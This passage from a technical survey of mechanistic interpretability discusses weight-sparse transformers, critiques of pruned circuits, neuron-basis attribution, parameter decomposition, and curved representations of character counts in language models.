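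In an early test on Pythia-70M, the error fell as the number of connections rose. At a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, such as a feature for capitalised words after "of", but others had no clear pattern. Reconstruction was poor throughout. In some dictionaries, most features were never active, and errors built up from layer to layer even with every connection switched on. Ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison also had many features that were never active, so sparse connections were not the only cause.

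Feature splitting makes sparse interactions harder to achieve. A later feature that depends on animals may need hundreds of inputs from features for elephants, lizards, cats and so on, instead of one input from an "animal" feature. The method also needs a lot of memory, because it uses a mask entry for every pair of features, and a large cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has trillions of pairs. The errors are too large for the test to show whether the computation in an ordinary model is this sparse, or whether the mask is more informative than a list of the largest virtual weights.

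### Training the transformer with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train the model itself so that few units interact. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which up to 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. They also kept only a quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

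A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units, so researchers can study the units directly, without a dictionary. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single channels of an attention head, and the points where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the stream. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.

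The models learned to predict Python code, and the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate a circuit, they trained a mask that keeps some nodes and fixes the rest at their average value over the training text. The training minimises the error on the task plus a penalty for each node kept, until the circuit reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

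Sparse models still need pruning, but the circuits that remain are much smaller. When pruned to the same loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

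1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer become active. One, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of mark. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for the quote detector and copies the value of the classifier. A positive value promotes a closing double mark, and a negative value a single one.

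The QK circuit uses one feature and the OV circuit uses another, and both are visible in the weights. The head's query has nearly the same value on all text, so this circuit also explains why the head attends where it does. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to find such a circuit without data from the task.

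Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a second head detects whether that average is above the threshold for a nested list. If the model works this way, it should mistake some long nested lists for flat ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, so the model should treat the list as flat.

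The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. An extra open bracket in a comment before a flat list could also make it predict two closing brackets. These tests are stronger evidence than a low loss because they use new inputs and the whole model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they count brackets similarly.

The three circuits that the researchers examined by hand are favourable cases, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day's work. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

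### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fastest GPU hardware multiplies solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues don't expect any improvement to make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. They also had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits interpretable.

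In a model of fixed total size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since each unit then has fewer connections. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers accepts the downside of having to train a new model because doing so makes the circuits clean. According to the post, the advantage over methods such as Jacobian SAEs is the certainty that absent weights can't interact or interfere.

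### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Knowing exactly which weights exist still doesn't guarantee that pruning finds the ones the model uses for a task. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. On two tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

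Drori then checked them against the unpruned models and found four kinds of problem.

One test used pruning to find a circuit for a meaningless task. The circuit had to predict "is" after an opening clause with a man's name, such as "when leo went to the woods,", and "when" after one with a woman's name. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was over 95% accurate. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", had about ten nodes. Because pruning can find a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, it may be building circuits instead of discovering them.

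A second problem was that pruning changed one head's attention. In the full model, the head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit works only because the remaining value channels are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name.

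Nodes also changed their roles. One node separates questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model you can't tell from its activation at the end of a sentence whether that sentence is a question or a statement.

The clearest failure was on new prompts. For "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the answer is "him". A circuit could find this by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Both rules work if the two names differ in gender, as they did in every prompt used for pruning. Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 circuits reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule.

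The last normalisation step may be part of the explanation. Removing most nodes makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the few remaining contributions count for more. When Drori fixed the divisor at its original value, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisor improved behaviour on the same-gender prompts in one model but made it worse in another.

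These results don't directly refute the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, but later wrote that using averages might have been more faithful, with circuits of around 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues used averages, checked their nodes by hand, and predicted mistakes of the full model. They had also written that their circuits fail stricter tests, in which a removed node can take any value it has in ordinary text. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

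Commenters on Drori's post agree that the tests are useful. One was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. Another, who works on splitting a model's weights into components, had seen similar failures and suggested that the effects of removed nodes can cancel out. Suppose three nodes contribute +1, +6 and −6 to the right answer. Keeping only the first leaves the total at +1, so the other two seem irrelevant. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove. It would remove only the +6, which would lower the total to −5 and make the circuit fail the test. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of prompts, or it could exploit noise to break even good circuits.

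Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly minimise task error, but says that someone should check this.

### Describing weights one at a time

Researchers can test sparse training without pruning by studying each weight on all kinds of text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) removes one weight from an MLP layer and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short programs meant to describe those places.

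A program's score comes from two tests. The first restores a removed weight only at the positions where the program predicts it matters, and the second restores it only at the other positions. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it at the predicted positions reduces the increase to 0.002, which recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it at the other positions reduces the increase to 0.009, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A program passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

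On text that the language model hadn't seen, 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed the test. In two models that Drori trained on the same stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70M, a dense model trained in the ordinary way, 0.4% passed. Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to describe, although most still have no short description that holds up. For ordinary models, the results confirm that single weights are poor units. The test shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to a computation.

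### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and added bridges, small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's before each attention and MLP layer. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models, switching from one to the other partway through. The output should stay close to the dense model's wherever the switch occurs.

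A bridge translates a change to one unit of the sparse model into a change to the dense model's activations. In a four-layer example, the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for quotation marks from double to single. The translated change sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second example, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

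Both channels were chosen by hand. The experiments each change what the dense model represents at one point, but they don't show that its weights connect those representations in the same way as the sparse model's weights do. Gao and colleagues consider a sparse counterpart of an entire frontier model prohibitively expensive, so they suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

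## Would units other than dictionary features give simpler circuits?

The number of connections in a circuit depends on the units we choose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and writes to four dimensions of the residual stream along the vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If we treat neurons as the units, we record one number and draw one connection to whatever reads the result, but if we treat the stream's dimensions as the units, the same computation takes four numbers (1, −1, 1 and 1) and four connections.

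Circuits of dictionary features might therefore look complicated because the features are the wrong units. Turner and colleagues suspected the same of the units in their tiny language model. Researchers have tried replacing dictionary features with the model's own neurons, pieces of its weights, and curved shapes that each represent a family of features.

### Going back to neurons

In the verb agreement experiments of Marks and colleagues, neuron circuits were far larger than feature circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), the team behind ADAG, argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this happened because earlier work measured neurons in the wrong place. It used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the layer's second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Before that point, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure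 during training for meaningful quantities to align with single neurons. No such pressure applies to the output coordinates. On the same verb agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations before the second matrix made circuits about 100 times smaller.

With integrated gradients, neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, another attribution method. Like attribution patching, RelP multiplies activations by gradients, but it computes the gradients with attention and normalisation frozen, as in a local replacement model.

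RelP also changes how the gradient passes through neurons. Llama's MLP layers use the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. SiLU reaches its minimum at $x=-1.28$, so its gradient there is zero even though its output is −0.28. An ordinary gradient would therefore assign no contribution to the input. RelP keeps $\sigma(x)$ fixed at 0.22, which gives the input a contribution of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, equal to the actual output.

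These layers also multiply pairs of numbers. If the factors are 3 and 2, multiplying each by its gradient gives 6 both times, for a total of 12, although the product is 6. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to the product. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement, matching SAE features. Neurons also require no dictionary training and introduce no reconstruction error. The method still found small circuits when the researchers withheld the second prompt of each pair, which matters for behaviours that have no natural prompt pairs.

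The connections between these neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, and needed about 100,000 edges to recover over 80% of the behaviour. That is an average of at least 100 outgoing edges per neuron. Even this mainly tests neurons rather than individual edges, because a neuron drops out of the circuit only when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

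The team also repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They excluded 12 neurons by hand, and tracing then produced 257. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

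The other 234 neurons are the main difficulty. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Even some of the selected neurons fit their descriptions only loosely. One in the Dallas group responds primarily to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un".

### Are neurons as easy to interpret as features?

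Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons directly with dictionary features in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They view an MLP layer as a memory in which each neuron has a key and a value. The key is the neuron's input weights, which determine when it is active, and the value is its output weights, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. An SAE's encoder and decoder have the same form, so the same benchmark can score both neurons and SAE features.

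The table gives some results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Absorption measures how much the units split up a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, and lower is better. Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier can detect concepts such as sentiment from the units' activations.

| Units | Absorption | Probing accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.087 | 0.846 | 70% |
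| Transcoder features | 0.025 | 0.854 | 64% |
| All neurons | 0.000 | 0.827 | 100% |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.000 | 0.768 | 16% |
| Model with random weights | 0.007 | 0.798 | 100% |

Neurons do nearly as well as the dictionaries, and people looking for units with a recognisable concept found them almost as easily among neurons as among SAE features. But a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, also comes close, so these two measures can't separate good units from poor ones very well. Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the original layer. They suspect that transcoders may invent features, but a real feature spread over many neurons would also lack a similar neuron.

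Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and gave graphs that traced more of the output back to the prompt. Arora and colleagues object that these tests selected neurons by how active they were rather than by how much they affected the output. A very active neuron may be irrelevant to a prediction, and the ten most active neurons in Gemma's layer explained only 16% of the variance.

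The two studies also handled units outside the circuit differently. Ameisen and colleagues counted everything outside the selected units as error. Arora and colleagues set the neurons outside the circuit to their average values, which preserves whatever those neurons contribute to every prompt of the task. They compared neurons with SAE features but did not run cross-layer transcoders on the same task and model. They suggest that their models' gated MLP layers, which multiply pairs of numbers, may encourage sparse neurons. A few hundred neurons could well be enough to control verb agreement in Llama even if transcoder features are easier to label and trace.

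### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Neurons and features are both units of activity. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into parts, each of which should carry out one small piece of the computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for parts that meet three conditions:

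- The parts add up to the model's original weights.
- The model needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each part is simple.

In this version, attributions estimate which parts an input needs, and a penalty on each part's singular values favours simple matrices.

The toy model of superposition, one of the method's test cases, has five features in two dimensions and shows what a correct answer looks like. Its natural parts are five matrices, each containing one column of the model's matrix $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They add up to $W$, and when only the first feature is active, the other four parts multiply zeros and aren't needed. A standard factorisation such as the singular value decomposition could not find these five parts, because it splits a matrix with two rows into at most two.

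Giving every part a value for every weight in the model would take too much memory, since each part would be as large as the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore uses smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix into

$$W=\sum_c U_c V_c^{T}+\Delta$$

where $V_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads, $U_c$ is the direction it writes, and $\Delta$ is a remainder that training keeps small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network estimates how much the model needs each piece on each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece with $g_c=1$ always stays at full strength, while one with $g_c=0$ can take any strength at all.

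The randomness prevents a trivial solution, which is to give each training example its own piece that produces the right output and call all the other pieces unnecessary on that example. This decomposition would be a lookup table unrelated to the model. It fails because the randomness leaves some of the "unnecessary" pieces switched on, and they spoil the output.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods recover the known mechanisms of toy models even when they use features in superposition, need several dimensions, or don't match single neurons, heads or layers. Researchers have also used the methods to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a small transformer trained for that purpose.

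### Parameter decomposition in a language model

Earlier work had applied the stochastic method to one layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues extended it to all the attention and MLP layers of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random strengths are rarely the most damaging ones, so they also added an adversary that searches for strengths that change the output as much as possible. The adversary catches pieces whose effects cancel, a problem that also led a commenter on Drori's post to propose an adversary for pruning. They also added a penalty on pieces that are needed on many different inputs, because a single piece can otherwise combine two unrelated functions.

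The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces in total and 205 on an average token. Running the model with only the necessary pieces, each weighted by its $g_c$, raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.99, the loss the original model had after 9% of its training. In an automated test, the pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Allowing up to eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number used, which suggests that the method avoids feature splitting.

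Parameter decomposition also predicted text better than transcoders for the same model with the same number of active units. The comparison was biased in its favour because it trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the training objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a consistent advantage.

The clearest gain is in attention, where a piece of a query or key matrix can extend across all the heads in a layer. A behaviour that the model spreads over several heads can therefore be a single interaction. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens, and both are needed on more than 96% of tokens. Removing their interaction from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

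Circuits built from these pieces can be large. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction in two ways. The first search required only that the selected pieces produce the prediction, and it kept six. These form two understandable routes, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other predicting a pronoun after "lost". The second search also required the prediction to hold even when an adversary could restore any of the discarded pieces, and it kept 150.

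| Probability of "her" | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Other pieces removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other pieces at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other pieces at adversarial strengths | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they do not account for the other processes in the model that favour different words and have to be suppressed. Random strengths did not reveal this problem. Other small circuits, including those that Drori found in weight-sparse models, could have the same problem, since most pruning methods do not include a test that could reveal it. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the whole graph of 150 pieces.

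It is unclear how much resistance to an adversary one should demand. The adversary changed the model's output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of the pieces labelled unnecessary can therefore still destroy the output. Some of this effect may come from harmless interference between pieces, since many of the 10,000 share a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The interference is normally too weak to matter, but an adversary can add up many small effects. Using weights instead of features as the units doesn't remove this interference.

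Identifying the pieces also doesn't explain how they combine. The edges in these graphs are again local gradients, and the neurons' nonlinear functions still lie between one piece and the next. For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues call their results attribution graphs and distinguish them from a full description of the computation. Rank one is also only a rough guide to simplicity, because one piece on the route from "princess" is needed both for female names and in scientific text.

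People can still edit a piece of the weights, though. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is needed almost only at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes so that it promotes "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the edit. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers chose this example because the model had pieces devoted to emoticons, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

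### One curve in place of many features

Some quantities vary continuously, and a dictionary can represent them only by dividing them into ranges. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are in the current line, although its input consists of tokens. In the main example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with the preceding space and its full stop, so the model starts a new line.

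An attribution graph represents the prediction of a line break with families of features. Some are active when the current line's character count is in a certain range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Others represent the width of the previous line. Together they activate features for the space remaining, which combine with features for the planned word to predict the break.

Ten features cover the character counts from 1 to 150, and usually two or three are active at a time. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count. The 150 averages lie along a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The directions of the ten features lie close to this curve, and mixing neighbouring features reproduces the stretches between them, so the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing.

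The curve becomes useful when the model compares two quantities. Suppose a count of $i$ characters is a point on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and a line width of $k$ is a point at $2k$ degrees. If an attention head rotates the first point by 10 degrees, the two points line up whenever $k=i+5$. The head then gives its highest score when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 80 characters wide. One rotation describes the head's behaviour for every width, whereas a description in terms of features needs a table of weights between every count feature and every width feature, and a reader would have to notice that the large weights lie on a diagonal.

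Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for a line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one such head's QK circuit transforms them, the similarity is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count.

A single head can't separate all the distances. In the circle example, the score is the same with three characters remaining as with seven, since both are two away from five. One of the real heads likewise gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

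The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a plane in three dimensions predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position before a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

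### Is the geometric description shorter and more predictive?

Using six dimensions instead of ten features only slightly simplifies the description of the character count, because the description must still specify the curve's path through those dimensions. It simplifies the interactions more, because a rotation replaces a table. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax". Splitting the weights into rank-one pieces might not avoid it, because a rotation of a six-dimensional space has rank six and would need at least six pieces.

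Interventions support the geometric account. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average for another count, in only the six dimensions, changed whether the model started a new line. Removing these dimensions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. But the ten features reconstruct nearly the same curve, so an intervention based on them might work about as well. Gurnee and colleagues give no score for how well the features alone predict line breaks, so it is unclear whether the geometric description predicts more or is only easier to understand.

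Another test used the attention heads and didn't rely on the shape of the curve. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly related to code or separators.

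The main objection is that someone has to know which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without features and made little progress. They didn't know that the model keeps the current character count separate from the line width, or that it represents the width only at line breaks. They learned both from the attribution graph. Even then, they understood the features only after testing them on text wrapped to known widths. Character counts are also easier to list and measure than most of what a model represents. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum", the researchers relied entirely on features. They know of no general method for finding such curves automatically.
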